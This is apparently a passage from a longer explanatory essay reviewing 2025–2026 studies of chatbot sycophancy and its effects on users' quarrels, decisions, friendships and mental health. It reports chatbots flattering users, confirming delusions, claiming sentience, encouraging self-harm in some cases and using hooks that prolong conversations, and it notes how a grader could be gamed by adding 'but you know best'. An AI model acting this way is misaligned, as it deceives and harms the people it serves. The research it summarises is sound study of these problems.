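But a product can also be less flattering when the buyer isn't the user. The father may not enjoy a robot that reminds him to drink water and do his exercises, and if he were paying, he might choose one that told him he looked well. His daughter may pay for the reminders because she cares more about his health than about whether he likes the robot. Parents likewise pay for toothbrushes and piano lessons that their children would not have bought. Having a separate buyer helps the user when the buyer wants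 what is good for the user and can find out whether the product provides it.

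## Do people prefer a flattering assistant, and what does it do to them?

Given the choice, the housebound father might decide that a flattering robot makes a poor nurse. Two large 2026 studies of how people respond to chatbot flattery reached nearly opposite conclusions about the market. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people trusted a chatbot more when it took their side, and concluded that market forces alone were unlikely to reduce flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people slightly preferred the less flattering of two chatbots. It also found that an ordinary, mildly flattering chatbot drew people away from their first inclinations.

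### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models three sets of messages and counted how often the replies explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

- The first set was 3,027 requests for advice that people had also answered, either as popular commenters on Reddit or as professional columnists.
- The second was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers decide who was in the wrong. The researchers used only posts where the verdict went against the writer.
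- The third was 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

One forum user had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. People judged that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

| Messages | Humans who endorsed the action | Average of 11 models |
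|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| Quarrels where readers blamed the writer | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Harmful or dishonest acts | no human answers | 47% |

The article's headline figure is that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, but the 49 is a difference in percentage points. A 49 per cent rise from the human rate of 39 per cent would give only 58 per cent, whereas the individual models' rates on the requests for advice range from 77 to 94 per cent in the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In relative terms, the models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did. The article does not explain how it combined the three sets. Their figures (48, 51 and 47) have a simple average of 49, but the last is not a comparison with humans.

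The percentages for advice and harmful acts leave out most replies, which neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. Among all replies to the requests for advice, GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the user's action in 19 per cent and rejected it in 2 per cent, while the human advisers endorsed it in 12 per cent and rejected it in 19 per cent. GPT-5 endorsed it in 39 per cent. None of the models rejected the user's action in more than about 7 per cent of replies, so they differed most clearly from people in how seldom they objected.

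Reddit commenters may be blunter than most people's friends, but Cheng and colleagues checked the forum's verdicts against the judgements of paid online workers and reached the same conclusion. Companies competing for the same users offered quite different amounts of approval. DeepSeek's model endorsed 71 per cent of the harmful acts, while Anthropic's Claude endorsed 29 per cent. The tests took place between March and August 2025, and all of these models now have successors.

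### What approval does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out what this approval does to people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a situation from the forum. In one such situation, a man at his brother's house for Christmas tells his parents and siblings that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, spends the rest of the day in tears. Some participants read a reply saying he had done nothing wrong, and others read one saying he was in the wrong.

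In the third experiment, people described a real quarrel of their own to GPT-4o and discussed it for eight rounds. The chatbot had hidden instructions to regard their behaviour as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on seven-point scales, after approval than after disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
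|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone of the reply varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, supposed source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smaller for real quarrels, perhaps because people had already made up their minds. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75 per cent of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval.

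Yet people rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. They also trusted the approving chatbot slightly more and were about 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

Labelling replies as AI-generated would probably not protect people from the influence of approval. Participants who believed that a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed that an AI had, but approval changed both groups' judgements about equally. A friendly tone made no clear difference to those judgements. Approval also seems to have had little effect on whether people considered the chatbot fair. When they wrote down their impressions of the live chat, 7 per cent of those who received approval described the chatbot as objective or unbiased, compared with 8 per cent of those who received disapproval.

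The approving chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than one in ten of its replies. Someone who hears only that her feelings make sense has less reason to ask how the other person felt.

### A chatbot with orders to disapprove

These experiments measured the difference between approval and disapproval. In the live chat, participants' belief that they were right averaged about 5.2 out of 7 with the approving chatbot and about 4.2 with the disapproving one. Every participant talked to one of the two, so the experiment can't show what people would have scored without any advice. Flattery could have caused the whole difference by raising scores, or none of it if criticism lowered them.

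Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval, so it was reasonable to leave them out. The result also suggests that a chatbot can seem to approve of what someone did without saying so. For example, someone who asks whether she behaved badly and gets a list of ways to feel better may conclude that she did nothing wrong.

The choice of quarrels in the live experiment also weakens its evidence of harm. The researchers chose quarrels in which either side might have a good case, such as one over going to an ex-partner's art show without telling one's current partner, so that participants would be open to changing their minds. A participant who left the chat surer that she was right may therefore have been right. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of harm, because outside readers had already judged the writer to be at fault.

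*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not increased the blame they placed on the other person or made them less willing to consider that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues measured different things, belief in being right and willingness to apologise, so the result doesn't contradict theirs. But it does suggest that some of the effect they found came from the disapproving chatbot.

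### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann included a group that the Science study lacked, people who made their decisions without talking to a chatbot. They recruited 1,510 Americans in March 2026 and gave each person ten decisions from a set of 30. Participants might divide money between a savings account and a stock fund, estimate a tax bill, decide how much of $3 to give to a stranger, or rate a policy that raised both incomes and prices. In most tasks, their decisions affected how much they earned.

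Each task had three steps:

1. The participant read about the decision and said which way she was leaning, for example towards giving the stranger a substantial amount.
2. She either went straight to the decision or first spent about three minutes talking to one of two chatbots. One behaved much like ChatGPT. The other had the same instructions plus an order to help her "feel confident in the way they're leaning".
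3. She made her final choice.

Suppose people who lean towards generosity give $2 on average and people who lean the other way $1. Talking to a chatbot could widen this gap by pushing people further towards what they already wanted, or narrow it by drawing them back. Conlon and Schwardmann call the gap polarisation. They measure it in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's choices vary in the same task, so that they can combine results measured in dollars, hours and ratings.

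| Before the decision | Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the person's leaning | Gap between the two groups | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 | – |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 | −0.03 |

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by this measure, and it also agreed with people and complimented them more often than not in each of the 30 tasks. Yet it reduced the gap by about a fifth. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chat.

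The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, and ten of these results passed a fairly lenient statistical test. Only one result in the other direction passed, in a task that asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. If the chatbot had no effect, about three of the 30 results would pass by chance. The average effect was similar for moral and non-moral decisions, and for questions with and without a correct answer.

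Conlon and Schwardmann also described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked them to predict the result. About 82 per cent expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would narrow it and that more sycophancy would have the opposite effect.

### How a biased adviser can still be useful

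Conlon and Schwardmann suggest one explanation, that people tend to overlook the reasons against what they already want to do. An invented example shows how this could produce both of their main results. Suppose the woman with the dog coats has thought of 80 per cent of the reasons for opening her shop but only 20 per cent of the reasons against it. A chatbot then gives her five reasons.

| The chatbot's five reasons | Expected number of new reasons for | Expected number of new reasons against |
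|---|---|---|
| 3 for, 2 against | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 for, 1 against | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 for, 0 against | 1.0 | 0 |

In the first row, most of the chatbot's reasons favour the shop, but most of the ones new to her count against it. With four reasons for and one against, the new reasons balance, so she has no cause to change her mind. If the chatbot gives only favourable reasons, she becomes more confident. This break-even point depends on what she already knew, so a woman who had thought about the rent would need a more balanced adviser to change her mind.

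This also helps explain why real people fared better than Chandra and colleagues' simulated users. Every fact the chatbot selected was new to the simulated users, while the people in this experiment could often have come up with the chatbot's supporting arguments themselves.

Other results fit the idea that people learned something. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat. This did not seem to be merely because people took more time, since the gap narrowed no more in tasks where they deliberated longer. The share of supporting arguments was also a better predictor of how far people moved than the amount of flattering language.

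The more sycophantic chatbot appears to have reduced errors less than the ordinary one, although not every version of the analysis confirms this. But it made people more certain that they had chosen well. Customers who judged the two chatbots by how certain they felt afterwards would therefore tend to pick the worse one.

### Why the results differ

Both studies found that stronger approval pushes people towards what they already think. Their conclusions differ on how much this matters in practice, partly because the studies addressed different questions.

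In most of the 30 tasks, the chatbot could give users information they lacked, such as how tax brackets work or that counting numbers for an hour is dull. In a personal quarrel, it has only the user's account, which may omit the user's own worst remarks. The most useful thing it can add is the other person's point of view, which the approving chatbot in the Science study usually left out.

People also have more at stake in a quarrel than in a choice between two investments. If the chatbot says she should put more in the savings account, she has made a small mistake at worst, but if it says she treated her sister badly, she has to think less of herself or admit it to her sister. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may do more harm where identity or pride is involved. The moral tasks in their experiment were about matters such as gifts to strangers, so they do not test this. The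 dog-coat shop falls somewhere between the two studies. The rent is a matter of arithmetic, but after two years of knitting, the woman may take a question about it as a comment on her talent.

The amount of flattery differed too. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot gave about three supporting arguments for every two opposing ones, while Cheng and colleagues instructed the approving chatbot in their live experiment to take the user's side every time. To check whether this was realistic, they gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without those instructions, and both endorsed users' behaviour at similar rates. The conversations already included the experimental chatbot's earlier replies, which may have encouraged the models to continue in the same way. Even so, the commercial models seem to be more one-sided about people's quarrels than about their investments.

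*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), by Rathje and colleagues, examined how chatbots affect people's views on four highly divisive political issues. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, it found no effect from standard chatbots, but chatbots explicitly told to agree or disagree sometimes shifted people's attitudes. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that one conversation with sycophantic AI can make political views more extreme. Both descriptions can be true because they concern different amounts of sycophancy. A chatbot set up to agree can have the effect described in the title, but standard products in 2025 apparently did not agree strongly enough to do so.

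### What people choose

The studies also measured preferences differently, and each compared the flattering chatbot with a different alternative. In the last of Ibrahim and colleagues' main studies, 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. They then said which one they would most like to keep talking to.

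| Study | Subject | Alternative to the flattering chatbot | How people expressed a preference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | own past quarrel | one with orders to disapprove | rated how likely they were to use it again | 13% higher for the flattering chatbot |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decisions | an ordinary, mildly flattering one | chose the same or a different chatbot for a later task | 1.5 points lower for the flattering chatbot |
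| Ibrahim and colleagues | own personal situation | a neutral one and a challenging one | named a favourite of three | 54.6% chose the flattering chatbot |

Unsurprisingly, people liked the approving chatbot better than one that found fault with whatever they had done. If anything, a 13 per cent advantage over such a chatbot is modest. A company deciding how much flattery to build in would not consider selling the disapproving chatbot, so this comparison has little bearing on its actual choice.

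Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison is closer to that choice. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They kept the same chatbot in about 65 per cent of all choices, and extra sycophancy lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.6. They were close to indifferent to sycophancy and cared more about the underlying model, since using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o raised the share by about five percentage points.

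Economists usually trust a choice with consequences more than a rating, because people take more care when the result affects them. But the consequences in Conlon and Schwardmann's study were tiny. The researchers carried out one choice for a randomly selected 1 per cent of participants, who got a few minutes with the chatbot they preferred. Nobody paid for a subscription or gave up a chatbot companion they had used for months.

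In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people who chose the flattering chatbot were no more likely than other participants to say their favourite gave the most useful advice, but they were more likely to say it understood them best. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave objective advice. So people can value a chatbot's company and its judgement separately, and for a personal problem a small majority chose company. The other 45 per cent preferred a neutral or challenging chatbot, and would be a large market for a firm that sold one. But if a firm offers only one version, a vote like this still favours the flattering one.

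Agreement may win people over more than compliments do. Conlon and Schwardmann mention Sun and Wang's *Be friendly, not friends* (2026), in which people trusted a chatbot more when it agreed with them about self-driving cars without flattering them, though their attitudes to the cars hardly changed. A company could therefore remove compliments such as "great question" from its chatbot and keep much of the commercial advantage of sycophancy.

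### Have companies already found the level people like?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current chatbots may be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best. Beyond that point, more validation starts to annoy users or seem false. This could explain why people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study liked some affirmation better than none, while people in Conlon and Schwardmann's study did not want more than an ordinary chatbot provides. If they are right, a company that only wants to please its customers has no reason to make its chatbot more flattering.

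The experiment supports only half of this idea. Suppose that people's liking for a chatbot depends only on its share of supporting arguments, and falls equally fast on either side of the best level. Participants slightly preferred a share of 62 per cent to one of 77 per cent, so the best level must be below the midpoint of about 70 per cent. But it could be 60 per cent, 50 per cent or even lower, because no participant tried a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one. To find out whether companies have gone past the level people like best, the researchers would have needed a third version that gave equal attention to both sides.

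The researchers compared their chatbots with 54 other models from eight companies, using the same opening messages. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About 65 per cent were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the stronger version. Sycophancy had risen slightly in newer models since 2024, but chance could explain the increase. Even if the rise was real, models would take about ten years to match the stronger version.

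This is good evidence against a race to flatter people more every year, at least over decisions like these, but it has gaps. The comparison covers only the first reply, and a model may agree more as the conversation goes on. About a quarter of the replies contained no arguments on either side that the analysis could count, and the researchers scored these as balanced, which makes the models look more alike. The comparison also can't include models that companies had withdrawn, so it would miss a brief excess of flattery like that of HH, the version of GPT-4o that users had preferred in an A/B test.

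Similar levels of sycophancy also don't prove that companies have measured what customers like and aimed for it. Companies train their models in similar ways, with overlapping text and similar raters, so they could reach the same level without knowing whether customers would prefer less. Even if companies do know how much validation people like best, that amount may be more than is good for them.

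### Who asks a chatbot, and about what

Average effects could also understate the harm if people mostly consulted chatbots on the tasks where flattery does the most damage. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore asked participants whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about the current task or save the conversation for a later one. People asked for help more often with complex tasks and with questions that had a correct answer, and less often with moral questions. They tended to want a chatbot for tasks where they later found it useful, and showed no preference for tasks where it reinforced their first inclination.

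Regular users did not seem more vulnerable. Those who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leaning than those who used it less, perhaps because they had learned to ask better questions. People who said that flattery was a drawback of AI were affected about as much as everyone else.

Outside the laboratory, however, nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked AI for relationship advice, according to a survey cited by Cheng and colleagues. The choice between ten tasks about money, voting and coffee can't show how often people would rather talk about their marriages, because none of the tasks covered that subject.

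### Three weeks of feeling understood

Most people who confide in a chatbot do so more than once, and they also have friends who might correct a false impression. Ibrahim and colleagues studied how repeated flattery affects those friendships. They first asked 228 people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. People valued care and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical information about equally from both.

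A sycophantic chatbot gave people what they said they wanted from friends. Among 391 people who discussed a problem of their own, those who talked to the sycophantic version felt more cared for and validated than those who talked to a neutral one, but they did not find the chatbot more informative.

In a further experiment, 592 people chose a friend, relative or partner they would normally ask for advice. After one conversation, those who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make this person understand them. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations, which means that if one person were picked at random from each group, the one from the sycophantic group would expect more effort about 55 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. People in the sycophantic group also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

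The longest study randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks, on subjects such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that agreement could do harm.

| After three weeks, compared with the neutral chatbot | Effect of the sycophantic chatbot |
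|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 |
| Satisfaction with real-life social contact | 5.51 instead of 5.70 out of 7 |
| Time spent with other people | no clear difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | no clear difference |
| Willingness to admit that one may be wrong | no clear difference |

People who used the sycophantic chatbot also felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral version. Ibrahim and colleagues think that feeling so well understood by the chatbot made other people's company less satisfying, and their statistical analysis is consistent with that. But the analysis can't show which came first, since a disappointing week with friends could also make a chatbot seem understanding by comparison.

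The fall in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed it in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. The group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, so the published comparison doesn't show whether the sycophantic chatbot made social life feel worse or the neutral one made it feel better. "More effortful" in the title refers to the effort people expected after a single conversation, not the effort they later needed.

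Still, this experiment is stronger evidence about flattery than one that uses a hostile chatbot for comparison, because it uses a neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was also more self-centred, and people were more inclined to follow it. They felt better after each conversation, but their emotional well-being over the three weeks was no higher than with the other chatbots.

### Liking, wanting and years of use

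Other trials lasting several weeks have also found that an AI's style made little difference to emotional well-being. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), by Kirk and colleagues. Kirk's team tested AI designed to seek a relationship with its users. They distinguished between liking the AI, which is the pleasure people get from a conversation, and wanting it, which is the pull towards the next one.

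Wanting something and enjoying it usually go together, but smokers may still want cigarettes they no longer enjoy. In the experiment on companion apps' goodbyes, people stayed longer when the app hinted that it had one more thing to say, but they didn't enjoy the conversation more. A company that measures success by visits can benefit from making people want to use its product, even if they don't enjoy it.

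Most of the trials in this section can't separate the two well because the researchers paid people to talk. Participants in the three-week study received a $10 bonus if they completed all twelve conversations, so their attendance does not show whether they would have come back unpaid. Their answers hint at a difference. Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, but they felt no better after each conversation than they had at the start.

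Three weeks of data also can't show what happens over three years. If the loss of social satisfaction kept growing at the same rate, average satisfaction would fall from 5.7 to about 2.4 within a year. If it stopped growing, the loss would stay below a fifth of a point, which few people would notice. The preference for the chatbot as an adviser changed early and then stayed about the same, which fits a loss that levels off slightly better than one that keeps growing.

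The effects could be larger in real use. The chatbots in the three-week study forgot each conversation after it ended, whereas a commercial assistant may remember a user's hopes and grievances for years. Users might also stop telling friends about their problems, leaving fewer people to notice bad advice. But the effects could also be smaller, since users may get bored of praise, and those whose chatbot has repeatedly been wrong about their relationships may ask somebody else next time.

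Customers' reactions to bad advice are especially hard to study in a short experiment because the consequences take time to appear. A company could run a better trial by giving randomly selected subscribers a franker chatbot for a year, then comparing them with other subscribers on how many renewed and what they thought of the decisions they had made. It would also need to contact people who had cancelled, since some might have lost so much money by following bad advice that they could no longer afford the subscription.

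## What records of real conversations show

Researchers paid most participants in those trials to talk to a chatbot. Records of ordinary use show what people ask without being paid, and sometimes whether they pressed thumbs-up afterwards. Anthropic's records give the most direct evidence on whether people approve of conversations that may be bad for them.

### How often a chatbot puts someone's judgement at risk

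Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. (Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of what paid raters reward.) They looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, with judgements that don't reflect her own values, or with actions she would later regret. A transcript rarely shows whether this happened, so they mainly measured the potential for it, in three forms:

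- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot supports a doubtful belief. In severe cases it confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong, or whether somebody is a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions that depend on her values, or sends personal messages that the chatbot wrote.

The woman with the dog coats could encounter all three in one evening if Claude told her the shop was sure to succeed, called her doubtful husband "toxic" and wrote a message for her to send him, saying so.

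To protect privacy, software read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed those where the question hardly arises, such as requests for code. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, and looked for signs that it had become real, such as a user's regret. On a test set that people had also rated, over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement.

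The table combines rates from the paper with those in Anthropic's summary of it.

| Form of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

At these rates, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Those could come from 76,000 people having one each, or from far fewer people having several a day. Sharma and colleagues can't tell which, because they examined each conversation separately.

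The rate varied widely by subject, as it did in Anthropic's figures on sycophancy. Software development came up in about 40 per cent of conversations, and under 1 per cent of those had moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion. That rate was about 8 per cent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent for those about health.

Reality distortion came most often from sycophantic validation and rarely from outright invention. The doubtful beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. In severe cases, Claude answered suspicions of a conspiracy with words such as "CONFIRMED".

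These rates do not measure flattery, because Claude can write a break-up message on request without agreeing that the partner deserves it. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient, because many of these users actively handed over their judgement to Claude.

### What users thought of those conversations

When Claude's users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, they share the whole conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 of these rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average.

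| Form of distortion | Ratings where there was moderate or severe potential | Ratings where there were signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | above average | above average |
| Value judgement | above average | below average |
| Action | above average | below average |

The middle column suggests that what users approve of in ordinary use can differ from what is in their interests, but it covers only potential harm. For example, someone who asks an AI for help with an apology, sends its draft unchanged and is forgiven has good reason to press thumbs-up.

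The method partly guarantees the low ratings in the last column. The signs of harm often included expressions of regret, and a person who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up in the same conversation. The ratings are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that people give bad advice low ratings once they have acted on it.

Reality distortion is more informative because a user can adopt a false belief without regretting it. People who adopted false beliefs, and in some cases appeared to act on them, still rated their conversations above average. A company that relies on ratings would count these conversations as successes.

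The comparison has other weaknesses. Perhaps few users rate their conversations, and those who do probably pick ones that went unusually well or badly. The ratings also can't show how the same people would have rated a franker answer, which might have earned even more approval.

Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic says that its models became less sycophantic from one generation to the next, so the rise needs another explanation. People may have had fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 500 are complaints about errors. If better models reduce the complaints to 200, the worrying share rises from 2 to 2.9 per cent, even though the number of worrying conversations stays the same. Users may also have become more willing to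 discuss private matters. A shift towards riskier subjects can't explain the whole rise, because the rate increased within those subjects too.

### What Anthropic's preference model rewarded

High ratings do the most damage if a company trains a model on them. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to lead a chatbot to take over the user's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each, and the preference model's highest-scoring reply was selected from samples of increasing size. If the model gave higher scores to replies that took over the user's judgement, those replies should have been selected more often as the samples grew.

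The share of these replies changed little. Imaginary judges that always chose or always avoided such replies showed that the samples left room for a change in either direction. The preference model was thus better than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but training with it would not remove the problem. A steady average could also hide increases on some prompts and decreases on others, as Shapira and colleagues found with factual errors.

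The model that graded the replies sometimes classified two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A company that trained a chatbot to satisfy this grader might get one that still takes over people's decisions but adds that the choice is theirs.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined OpenAI's records with a trial the company ran with the MIT Media Lab. It studied emotional use, loneliness and dependence, but did not measure flattery separately.

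A November 2024 survey of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from very heavy users. The heavy users were slightly more likely than the others to regard ChatGPT as a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, though only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The survey probably missed many voice mode users because it appeared on the website, while voice mode had started out on phones.

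Software also searched the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users for signs of emotion, such as affection or requests for support. Most showed such signs rarely or never, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, emotional use stayed level or declined for most users and grew for a few. An average over all customers would miss this small group, just as it would miss the susceptible 2 per cent in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

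Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people for the trial, of whom 981 finished. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and received $100 for completing the study. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or whatever they liked.

By the end of the trial, participants were on average less lonely but also socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The participants who used ChatGPT most became lonelier and socialised less than the others, and also reported more emotional dependence.

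These results do not establish that heavy use harms people, because participants, not the researchers, chose how much they used ChatGPT. Those with less social contact at the start used it slightly more (a correlation of −0.09, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). The correlation between time with ChatGPT and the change in social contact was clearer but still small, at −0.22. Time with ChatGPT therefore accounts for only about 5 per cent of the differences in how people's social lives changed.

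A separate analysis found that heavy use still predicted less social contact after adjusting for people's starting levels. This adjustment can't account for events during the month. For example, someone whose partner leaves in the second week will probably see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more, even if the chatbot has no effect on her.

Voice users did better than text users when the researchers compared people with similar amounts of use, but adjusting for time in this way can reintroduce the bias that random assignment was meant to remove. Random assignment makes the whole voice and text groups comparable, but the type of chatbot can affect how long different kinds of people talk. If a pleasant voice encourages lonely people to stay longer, a voice user and a text user with the same number of minutes may have started out quite different.

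The engaging voice produced more emotional cues than the neutral one, but it was less clear that participants responded with more of their own. Among the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT the most, the largest group had the engaging voice and no set topic. This is only weak evidence that an engaging personality can increase use, because that tenth was about 98 people spread over nine combinations of voice and topic.

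### Nineteen people who came to harm

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The messages came through a public survey and the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Some participants had already appeared in news reports, and journalists had confirmed the events in their logs.

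About half of the logs contained invented scientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel, and about half contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and used Google's Gemini to find them. On a test sample, Gemini's labels agreed with the majority of human readers 78 per cent of the time.

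| What the software or researchers found | How often |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gave the user or the conversation grand significance | 37.5% of its messages |
| Chatbot presented itself as sentient | 21.2% of its messages |
| User showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested help after a user expressed suicidal thoughts | 56% of 69 cases |
| Chatbot encouraged or enabled self-harm in such cases | 10% |

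In one conversation, a chatbot called a user's idea "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP", which is the kind of praise that someone with a business idea would like to hear.

Moore and colleagues report that sycophancy appeared in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages, though a chart in the same paper shows over 70 per cent. Both figures may overstate flattery, because their definition of sycophancy includes summarising what the user said to show understanding, which good listeners also do. The 37.5 per cent figure is better evidence of flattery. They also report in two places that chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of cases, but give 17 per cent in another, which may be a mix-up with the share of cases in which chatbots discouraged violence.

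Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Claims by the chatbot to be sentient were also associated with longer conversations. Such messages may increase engagement, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to talk about love and consciousness.

These logs are strong evidence of what chatbots said to these particular people, but they can't show how common such cases are, since the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. They also can't show which chatbot behaviour caused the harm, because the study had no comparison group of equally heavy users who came to no harm. If chatbots flattered those users just as often, flattery alone would not explain why only some users were harmed. About four-fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o,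 so the percentages may not hold for newer models, though GPT-5 also produced sycophantic and delusional replies in the logs.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers a larger set of 185 reports from users or people who knew them, and rates delusions as present in 102. The larger set gives a fuller picture of how the harm occurs, but it still can't show how often it occurs.

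### Seven users in ten thousand

The best-known rates come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 what percentage of ChatGPT users showed signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The last column applies those percentages to the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
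| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each problem, had outside clinicians review them, and used them to detect relevant conversations. It did not diagnose anybody. It counted attachment as a concern if it seemed to interfere with the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

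Detection is difficult when a condition is this rare. Suppose that 500 users in a million really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80 per cent of them finds 400. If it also wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of everyone else, it adds another 300. The company would then report 700 users, or 0.07 per cent, although 300 of them were false alarms and it had missed 100 real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

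OpenAI also reported that its clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. This figure doesn't measure how accurately the company identified users in distress.

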